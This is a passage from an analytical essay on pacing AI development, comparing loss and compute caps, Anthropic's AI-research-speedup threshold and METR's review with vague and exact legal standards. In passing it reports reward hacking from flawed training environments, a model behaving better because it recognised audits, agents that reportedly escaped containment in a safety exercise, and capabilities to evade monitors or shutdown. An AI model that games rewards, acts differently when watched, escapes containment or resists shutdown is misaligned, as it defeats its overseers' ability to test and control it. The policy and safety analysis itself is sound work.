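| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are OpenAI's. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit of 0.279 would not have distinguished between the three Claude models, although the last scored about 10 points higher than the first. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025, including the change to models that reason at length before answering.

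A limit on loss would still slow developers down if they need better pretraining to keep improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much by measuring how quickly capability had risen among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test, with the same pretraining loss. It rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. On this estimate, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because developers would move money and researchers into the stages the cap didn't cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

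Kaplan also expects developers to make their loss look worse. Many ordinary training choices can raise a model's measured loss without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would give up very little. To lower its score on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately falsify the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the falsification. A limit based on a proxy generally works better if the regulated party needs a good result on the same measure for some other reason.

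Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to use weaker base models and much more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers the riskier stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. If a reward is badly designed, intense training can teach the model to maximize it without doing the task properly. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

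As further evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. Those built on larger, stronger base models scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to settle the matter. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audits than it would elsewhere.

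OpenAI has a reason to worry about pretraining instead, because as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Part of the two companies' disagreement is about which stage of training produces behaviour that people will miss, and neither has published evidence that comes close to resolving it.

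Despite their disagreement, Pachocki and Kaplan would both supplement loss with other measures. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements" and had already acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Kaplan links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait some days before using a new internal model for capability research. On 30 November, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

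### Comparing laboratories and checking for manipulation

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different texts and divide text into tokens differently, so the much lower losses in the table above for Anthropic's 2024 models do not show that they predict text better than OpenAI's later models. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence, and each has a total loss of 12 on it. The loss per token is 1.0 if one company's system divides the sentence into 12 tokens, and 0.75 if the other's divides it into 16.

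Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would place Anthropic's models much closer to a common limit. An authority could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would be easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

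Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They think a third party could fairly easily prepare one text for testing every company's models, but they are more worried about manipulation. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would satisfy any limit on how low loss may go.

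Auditors would spot that trick at once. To find a subtle one, they would need much more access, including to the training code and data, and they might have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Keeping the test text secret while publishing the limit would also help, much as Lazear's police can publish the speed limit and conceal their patrols. A company that didn't know the text would find it harder to make its model do badly on that text alone.

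It may be unclear whether a company is manipulating the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a developer that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. This might be a better way to train, an attempt to evade the limit or both. Auditors would have to decide, so an exact limit on loss would still require the kind of judgement that a vague standard does, though about a much smaller question. The researchers consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

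Their other main concern is a build-up of unused progress, or overhang. Researchers at a company that had reached the limit would keep finding better algorithms. A rival that stole these, or the company itself if it broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly. Japan did something similar with the *Mogami* cruisers, which were ready to take larger guns soon after the naval treaties lapsed. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a basic flaw in any limit on the models that companies train. He would prefer to cap the computation companies use or delay their use of new models.

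Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the limit, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic progress as well. They expect others to notice the worst manipulation, and the companies could then amend the standard. Even a temporary delay gives researchers more time to work on safety, and overhang makes the delay harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. A limited agreement could do damage by replacing a better one, but they think a first standard is more likely to make others easier to add. They are less confident that a cap on loss would be enough, because existing base models may already be good enough for a company to reach superhuman AI research through later training alone.

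The case for adoption depends heavily on who checks compliance. Larsen and colleagues support adoption only if a reasonable third party adjudicates. A flawed numerical limit can improve from one version to the next if there is a competent auditor. Otherwise, each company would measure its own loss, using its own tokens and text.

### A capability threshold judged by the company

Anthropic already has a threshold based on how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than on proxies such as compute and loss. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat this speedup as grounds for sabotage. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from July 2026. The company meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed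 much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

"Twice as fast" is an exact number, but the terms around it are vague, so someone has to choose a measure of overall capability, decide when AI began to contribute much, and judge what is plausible. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

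A company that reports 1.97 as "not yet" two is correct, but "about two" would have told its readers more. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

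In a longer investigation from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

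METR's main calculation used AECI scores and gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once it included Anthropic's newer internal releases. An authority that looked only at public models could therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

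With results like these, the burden of proof matters a great deal. If Anthropic needs to act only when the rate has clearly doubled, it can wait when the interval starts at 1.5. If it has to act unless it can rule out a doubling, the same interval means it should already have acted. The same problem arose with nuclear tests close to 150 kilotons.

The condition about what caused the acceleration adds more doubt. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. According to Cotra, though, the policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

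Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but keeping the information from competitors also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic wrote the threshold, supplied the data, made the judgement and decided how much of the evidence to release. Under a global ban, the authority would need to at least make the judgement and decide what to release.

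In November 2026 Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Three months earlier its public position had been "not yet". The new assessment appeared in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Stronger models may explain some of the change, but the readers were also different. Investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so a company has good reason to warn them about anything that might be true.

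## Vague standards and arbitrary enforcement

Anthropic could read its own threshold generously because nobody else had the power to interpret it. An enforcement authority with that power could make the opposite mistake and stretch a vague prohibition to cover developers it disliked, while overlooking the same conduct by developers it favored. Legal philosophers worried about this kind of selective enforcement long before AI became a concern.

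In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each case without general rules, then writes a code but keeps it secret. He also makes laws that apply to the past, make no sense to anyone, contradict each other, demand the impossible or keep changing. His last code is well written, but he ignores it when he judges cases. Fuller argued that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways would have no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. In his view, people owe obedience to the published rules because the government has undertaken to judge them by those rules.

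The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wanted governments to follow rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee how officials would use force and plan their lives accordingly. He thought a rule's certainty often mattered more than its content. For example, it makes little difference whether everyone drives on the left or the right. He also thought one could trace the decline of the rule of law through the spread of words like "fair" and "reasonable" in legislation. On this view, a limit of 10^24 FLOP can be arbitrary without that being a serious fault. But the choice of a training limit matters more than the choice of which side to drive on, because a limit in the wrong place could be disastrous.

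Neither Fuller nor Hayek wanted to reduce all law to numbers. Fuller warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness, and observed that "fairness" can have a reasonably definite meaning among merchants who share the same commercial customs. Hayek later argued that a judge who follows widely shared ideas of justice may be more predictable than one who follows only the written text. AI developers have few such shared ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic don't even agree about which stage of training is riskier, so they would interpret a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" training differently.

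### How American courts treat vague laws

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that a criminal law violates this guarantee if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it as they like.

*Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned a Florida vagrancy ordinance that applied to "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and anyone strolling about "without any lawful purpose or object". The penalty was up to 90 days in jail. Police arrested Margaret Papachristou, another white woman and two Black men for "prowling by auto" as the four friends drove from a restaurant to a nightclub. The officers denied that race had influenced them, and said that the group had stopped near a used-car lot that had been broken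 into several times. In another case covered by the decision, police arrested two men who were waiting downtown for a friend to lend them a car, because they had no identification and the officers didn't believe their story.

The justices struck down the ordinance unanimously. Justice William Douglas wrote that it gave people no fair notice and gave the police almost unlimited discretion. Some of its terms, such as the one for people who walk at night, were fairly easy to understand, but they covered so many harmless people that the police could choose whom to arrest. A very broad ban on AI research could create the same problem even if its wording were clear. If it covered every improvement in training efficiency, thousands of researchers might break it, and inspectors would decide which of them to pursue.

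In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law on people who loitered or wandered the streets. The law required them to identify themselves and explain their presence if a police officer asked and the circumstances suggested that public safety required it. A state court had interpreted this to mean "credible and reliable" identification, and the Supreme Court objected that each officer could decide what qualified. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who often went for long walks, about fifteen times in less than two years. He was prosecuted twice and convicted once. The Court also said that the vagueness doctrine's more important purpose was to limit the police, rather than to give people notice. A global authority that demanded "credible and reliable" evidence of safety before a training run would be open to the same objection.

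*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem of judging AI in advance. A federal law required at least fifteen years in prison for anyone who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony named some crimes and also covered any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received a fifteen-year sentence partly because he had once been convicted of possessing a sawn-off shotgun. Judges had to ignore what he had done with the shotgun, imagine the ordinary case of that crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court had tried four times in the previous eight years to explain how to do this before it gave up and held the clause void for vagueness.

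Justice Antonin Scalia objected to combining an uncertain amount of risk with an imaginary case. His opinion did not disturb the many laws that apply a "substantial risk" standard to a person's real conduct. An authority reviewing a planned training run would have a similar problem to the one Scalia described, because it would have to imagine the system that such a run normally produces and decide whether that system was too dangerous.

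Montana's speed laws allow an unusually direct comparison between a vague standard and a number. From late 1995 the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, and required drivers only to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. In 1996 a police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles per hour on a dry road in daylight. The officer thought 85 was too fast but did not say what speed would have been lawful, and the state's attorney general couldn't say either when the judges asked. Montana's supreme court struck down the standard in 1998, and the legislature set a limit of 75 the following year.

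American courts still allow a good deal of vagueness. In 1913 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, observing that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating a matter of degree. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that businesses can be expected to study the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. This reasoning applies well to a large AI company, which has lawyers and only a few expensive projects to ask about, but less well to a graduate student who has thought of a better training algorithm.

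### Journalists who censor themselves

The court cases show whom vague laws caught, but not how many others changed their behaviour to avoid trouble. Political scientists have studied this in China, where officials deliberately leave many limits on speech unclear. In *Amplifying Silence* (2012), Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid asked why most Chinese journalists and lawyers avoid politically sensitive work when the state punishes far fewer than 1 percent of them. Part of their answer was "control parables", stories that colleagues tell each other about someone who went too far. Since nobody knows exactly where the limit was, listeners draw their own lessons and often stay well away from anything similar. In *Media Politics in China*, Gardner (2018) summarises the finding by saying that journalists often censor themselves more than they need to.

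*Pressing Back* (Hassid, 2010), which draws on 14 months of fieldwork and nearly 19,000 newspaper articles, reports that Chinese censors usually act after publication, so a reporter may learn weeks or months later that a story was unacceptable. One journalist spent weeks investigating a corrupt official, but a rival newspaper published first. The story attracted so much attention that the propaganda department banned further articles on the subject, and the journalist's work was wasted. The Beijing playwright Si'an Chen, who had recently been unable to open a play, told ChinaFile that "they never explicitly tell you what is off-limits". The theatre guessed that the problem was the play's references to the pandemic.

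Hassid found that uncertainty kept most journalists cautious but gave a few room to test the limits, mainly younger and better-educated reporters who saw their job as helping the nation to develop. Maria Repnikova interviewed 120 journalists, officials and experts for the book that Gardner reviews, and concluded that critical journalists used the ambiguity to expand what they could report. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, officials told the media to concentrate on positive stories, but some reporters investigated the deaths of as many as 5,000 students in badly built schools. They could do this largely by blaming local officials and keeping a constructive tone, until the authorities tightly restricted further coverage.

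This freedom depended on officials continuing to tolerate it. Gardner argues that the space for critical reporting has shrunk considerably under Xi Jinping, and many journalists have left the profession. Stern and Kevin O'Brien argue in *Politics at the Boundary* that, outside a number of well-patrolled forbidden zones, mixed signals about what is permitted are a key feature of the Chinese state. A government that never wrote down a limit can move it without announcing the change, and people learn of the new limit when the government punishes someone.

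Vagueness seems to have worked well for the Chinese government, which wanted journalists to write less than it could openly forbid. An AI authority might also be pleased if researchers kept well away from the limit. But the reporters who continued were the ones most determined to test it, much as in the calculation where a hidden limit made a moderate developer stop early but an ambitious one ignored it. The authority would also lose work it needed, because researchers who teach a model to deceive its monitors in order to improve the monitors would have good reason to worry about a loosely worded ban. The comparison has limits, though, because a journalist tests the rules in public, while a developer can train a model in secret.

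### Picking quarrels and provoking trouble

Chinese prosecutors can also apply one criminal offence to many kinds of behaviour. Article 293 of China's criminal law punishes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which includes beating or intimidating people, damaging property and causing serious disorder in a public place. The usual maximum sentence is five years. In 2013 China's highest court and prosecution office extended the offence to some false statements online by treating the internet as a kind of public place. According to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, prosecutors have used it against online speech, political campaigning, vandalism, assault and public tantrums. Chinese lawyers call it a "pocket crime" because it can cover almost anything.

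Sixth Tone describes a case in which defence lawyers found a clever argument against the original charge facing a defendant named Ding. Prosecutors responded by charging Ding instead with picking quarrels, a significantly more serious crime that required only 2,000 yuan of damage, less than the original charge did. So part of this famously vague offence has an exact threshold, and in Ding's case that threshold made prosecution easier. A number limits officials only if they can't get around it by choosing another charge. If an AI treaty banned both training above 10^24 FLOP and conduct that "undermines verification", an authority that couldn't prove a developer had exceeded 10^24 FLOP might use the second clause.

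### Pollution inspectors who choose their targets

Discretion can also make enforcement much better. The Indian state of Gujarat has strict numerical limits on industrial pollution but too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. A J-PAL summary describes a trial that researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections and left the rest as they were. Each chosen plant had one extra inspection in the first quarter and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, which averages about three a year. The regulator couldn't choose which of the 481 to visit.

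The treatment doubled the rate of inspections but only slightly improved compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the trial to model the regulator's choices. In their simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about pollution.

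This seems to contradict the trial in Rajasthan, where police did better by moving checkpoints away from the most promising roads. But drivers can take another road once they learn where the police are, while a factory can't easily move. The dirtiest plants were also worth repeated visits because they had the most pollution to cut. An AI authority would probably want to combine the two approaches, concentrating on the developers it considers most ambitious and checking some others at random in case it has misjudged them.

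Duflo and colleagues found a benefit from letting officials in Gujarat decide where to inspect. Officials also decided when to impose costly punishments such as closing a plant, but inspectors enforced published emissions limits and did not decide afterwards how much pollution was too much. The threefold difference in the simulations came from changing who chose the inspections, with the law unchanged. The results therefore don't support a vague definition of dangerous training.

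### Officials who move people across an exact line

Even an exact threshold leaves officials some discretion if they control the measurement. Under American federal law, someone who traffics in enough crack cocaine receives at least ten years in prison, with few exceptions. In August 2010 Congress raised the quantity from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle's *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (2025) examined 50,273 cases sentenced from 1999 to 2015. Only about 0.5 percent of cases before the change involved 280 to 290 grams, and the share rose by 3.3 percentage points afterwards.

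The dealers probably hadn't changed how much they carried, since records of drug seizures contained no similar cluster. Prosecutors can legally influence the quantity because the sentence depends on how much a defendant was responsible for trafficking, rather than how much the police found. They can count amounts that an informant describes or that other members of the same group sold. Most of the extra cases at 280 grams seem to have come from below the threshold, which suggests prosecutors were counting more drugs to reach the ten-year minimum. About 30 percent of prosecutors were responsible for the increase.

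The rise was more than two and a half times as large for Black and Hispanic defendants as for white ones. Before 2010, the quantities between 60 and 280 grams were almost the same for both groups, which counts against the explanation that Black and Hispanic defendants were involved with more crack. Because the sample had only 544 white defendants after the change, Tuttle also tested whether the gap could be due to chance by randomly placing white defendants in the cluster at the rates observed for Black and Hispanic defendants. A gap as large as the real one appeared in 6 of 500 attempts. A measure of racial hostility in each state, based on how often people searched Google for a racial slur, could account for most of the gap. Tuttle regards this as suggestive evidence of prejudice.

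In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury, not a judge, must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum sentence. In prosecutors' case files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–13 to 6.8 percent in 2014–16. The threshold stayed at 280 grams, but prosecutors now needed better evidence to reach it.

These prosecutors put people just above a limit, and inspectors could do the same with training compute. Suppose they know that a cluster could have performed at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP while it was running, but not what percentage of that capacity the developer used. If they assume 30 percent, the run used 9 × 10^23 FLOP and was legal under a limit of 10^24. If they assume 40 percent, it used 1.2 × 10^24 and was illegal. They could also decide that two runs belonged to the same project and add their compute together, as American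 prosecutors do with the drug quantities of a ring's members.

Police in Florida use similar discretion to help drivers. The fine for going 10 miles per hour over the speed limit is about $75 higher than for going 9 over. According to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), the Florida Highway Patrol wrote more than 30 percent of its speeding tickets from 2005 to 2015 for exactly 9 over, and less than 1 percent for either 8 or 10. Officers evidently recorded lower speeds than they had measured. White drivers received 34 percent of their tickets at 9 over, compared with 25 percent for minority drivers.

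The records don't contain the speeds that officers originally measured, so the gap might have arisen because minority drivers were going faster. But about a third of officers almost never gave the discount, so their tickets indicate how fast the drivers they stopped were going. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello 2018), an earlier version of the research, checked that lenient and strict officers were stopping similar drivers, and found that minority drivers were only slightly faster. It estimated that 83 percent of the gap within the same area would have disappeared if officers had treated minority drivers as they treated white ones. The version published in 2021 estimates that 42 percent of officers discriminated, so dismissing the worst 5 percent would have achieved little. Moving lenient officers to areas with more minority drivers would have removed almost all of the difference in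 who received discounts.

Speed cameras like the ones in Germany record drivers' speeds without leniency. Records taken directly from AI chips could similarly limit inspectors' discretion, provided the inspectors couldn't alter them.

The published thresholds also made the unequal treatment possible to discover. If federal law had required ten years for "a serious quantity" of crack, Tuttle would have had no new cluster at 280 grams to investigate. Prosecutors might have treated Black and white defendants just as differently, but bias would have been much harder to distinguish from honest disagreement about what was serious.

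### A proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, has a much more open-ended definition of what it bans than a compute limit would. The act would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has safety rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

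The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. These presumably include the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Common Dreams lists among the prohibited capabilities.

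The summary does not identify which humans a system would have to match. Suppose a model does better than the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 but better than the best specialists at only 10. It could count as superintelligent when compared with average adults, but probably not when compared with specialists. Someone would also have to decide which 100 tasks to use. "Easily" is just as unclear, because a modification that takes a large laboratory one afternoon might be impossible for a small company. As in *Johnson*, a court would have to imagine something that hadn't happened, in this case a modified version of the system.

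The prohibition concerns what a system can do, so even a shutdown test, which seems more concrete, may not settle whether a model violates it. A model may obey every order to stop during testing while still being able to disobey. Any capable programming agent can probably write code that restarts a stopped program. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. A regulator could reasonably argue that agents able to do this could also evade a shutdown command, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that breaking out of a test isn't the same thing.

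Reason titled its article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The sponsors may not see this as much of an objection, since Sanders argued that companies admit they don't fully understand their systems and that letting them build more advanced ones would be irresponsible. If the Act clearly covered every leading model, it would be severe, but companies would know that it applied to them. It is more troubling if the Act's coverage is unclear and a regulator can choose which companies to pursue, as the police could in Jacksonville.

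The bill's supporters can also point out that the pause would last until the new regulator had "clear rules and model review processes". Developers could then find out what the regulator would accept before building anything new, which is the kind of inquiry the Supreme Court relied on in *Hoffman Estates*. But the permanent ban would still depend on the broad definition unless the regulator's rules also defined superintelligence. Reason reported that by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover fewer systems, but someone would still have to decide how much of the work an AI may do before it counts as the builder.

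American officials can also exercise discretion over AI without a vague law, as they did when they suddenly required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the published export limits. Frequent changes, one of King Rex's mistakes, make it hard to plan even when each version of the law is exact.

### When nobody can leave the jurisdiction

Papachristou and Lawson could appeal to judges who didn't work for the police, but under MIRI's draft no outside court would review the global authority's decisions. American vagueness doctrine would not bind the authority either. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court has a similar principle, requiring judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. But that principle protects individuals on trial, while an AI authority might sanction a whole country or destroy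 a data centre without a trial.

A researcher under a worldwide ban could change jobs, as many Chinese journalists did, but could not take the same research to another country. If the authority bombed one data centre for violating an unclear standard, every laboratory would hear about it and try to work out what the victims had done wrong. The journalists Stern and Hassid studied drew broad lessons from much milder punishments.

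Governments are in a stronger position than vagrants or journalists. A nuclear-armed state that considers a judgement unfair can threaten to retaliate, so an authority with vague powers would probably use them mainly against weaker countries. This is more likely if the two founding members in MIRI's proposal can each block decisions against themselves. Smaller countries could foresee this when deciding whether to join or to let inspectors in. Fuller's bargain applies to them quite directly, because they would give up large computing clusters in exchange for a promise that the authority would judge everyone by the same rules.

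They would also find it hard to prove that the authority had broken that promise. Tuttle had more than 50,000 cases, and Florida's officers each wrote hundreds of tickets, but a global authority might review only twenty large training runs in several years. Suppose it stopped three of the ten from its leading members and six of the ten from other countries. Even if it had treated everyone alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 37 percent of the time. Statistics alone could not settle the dispute, so the excluded countries would need to see the authority's reasons for each decision, including decisions to let a run go ahead.

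## Legal regimes that combine exact limits with broader prohibitions

Several existing laws pair an exact limit with a broad prohibition, so someone who narrowly complies with the limit may still be breaking the law. The laws on chemical weapons, drugs and tax have been in force long enough to provide evidence of how this combination works in practice.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list. It covers any toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine and research, and the type and quantity must fit the purpose. The Convention therefore allows a waterworks to use chlorine to treat water but bans its use in a bomb.

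The exact part of the Convention is a set of lists, called schedules, that determine what a plant must declare and when inspectors may routinely visit. The amounts below are annual.

| Chemical | Schedule | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1 | 100 grams | any declared plant |
| Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
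| Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | none | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Staying below a threshold reduces scrutiny but doesn't make a prohibited use lawful. For example, a factory that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year doesn't have to declare it, but it still may not use the gas as a weapon.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to escape a future treaty, according to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the programme. None was on the Convention's schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Russia denied any part in the attack, but under the broad prohibition it could not argue that an unlisted poison was allowed. In November 2019, members agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules,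 which they had never changed before, and the listing took effect the following June. About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The Convention's inspectors found that the agent resembled the new entries but was not listed.

Leaving the Novichoks off the schedules still did some damage, because for two decades nobody had to declare them. Governments were reluctant to publish the agents' formulas. In 2013 the scientific board that advises the Convention's inspectors wrote that it had too little information to comment on the Novichoks, although Mirzayanov had published their structures in a book five years earlier.

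The scope of the broad prohibition is also unclear, because it makes an exception for toxic chemicals used in law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Members did not decide until 2021, over Russia's objections, that spraying such drugs falls outside this exception.

By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under inspection. The Convention has been much less successful against small secret programmes. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the first 25 years.

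A test based on purpose would be harder to use for AI. Someone who makes a nerve agent for an assassination intends the harm, while a company that trains a dangerous system may intend only to sell office software. A broad AI clause would therefore have to refer to what a system might do, which would raise the same difficulty that American courts could not resolve in *Johnson*.

### Designer drugs

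American drug law covers the drugs on its exact lists and also unlisted substances that are similar to them. Chemists used to alter a molecule slightly each time officials banned one, so in 1986 Congress passed the Analogue Act. It applies to a substance whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists. The substance must also have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does, and the seller must intend people to consume it.

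Chemists have no agreed test for substantial similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Federal Analogue Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET. Chemists, including some at the Drug Enforcement Administration, had disagreed about whether AET was similar enough to a listed drug.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court heard the case of Stephen McFadden, who had supplied "bath salts" to a video shop in Virginia. He labelled them unfit for human consumption but compared them to cocaine when he marketed them. The Court ruled that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The justices thought this requirement eased any problem of vagueness. It helps only partly, because a seller who knows a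 molecule's structure may still honestly misjudge whether a jury will find it similar to a controlled drug's.

An AI authority could require proof of knowledge only for punishment. A researcher who accidentally discovered a dangerously efficient training method would have to stop, but would face no punishment unless they had understood what they were doing.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect rather than their similarity to banned ones. It bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Any new drug with that effect is covered automatically, so a chemist can't avoid the ban by changing a molecule. But the definition left doubt about poppers, a common party drug. The government's scientific advisers concluded that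 poppers fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, and ministers agreed. Two years later, in a case about laughing gas, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count.

A Home Office review in 2018 found that the Act had largely ended open sales, and that 332 shops had closed or stopped selling the products. The share of adults who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 percent. But street dealers took over much of the supply, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths in England and Wales linked to new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The Act probably didn't cause all of the early fall, because ministers had moved many synthetic cannabis products under an older and stricter law in December 2016.

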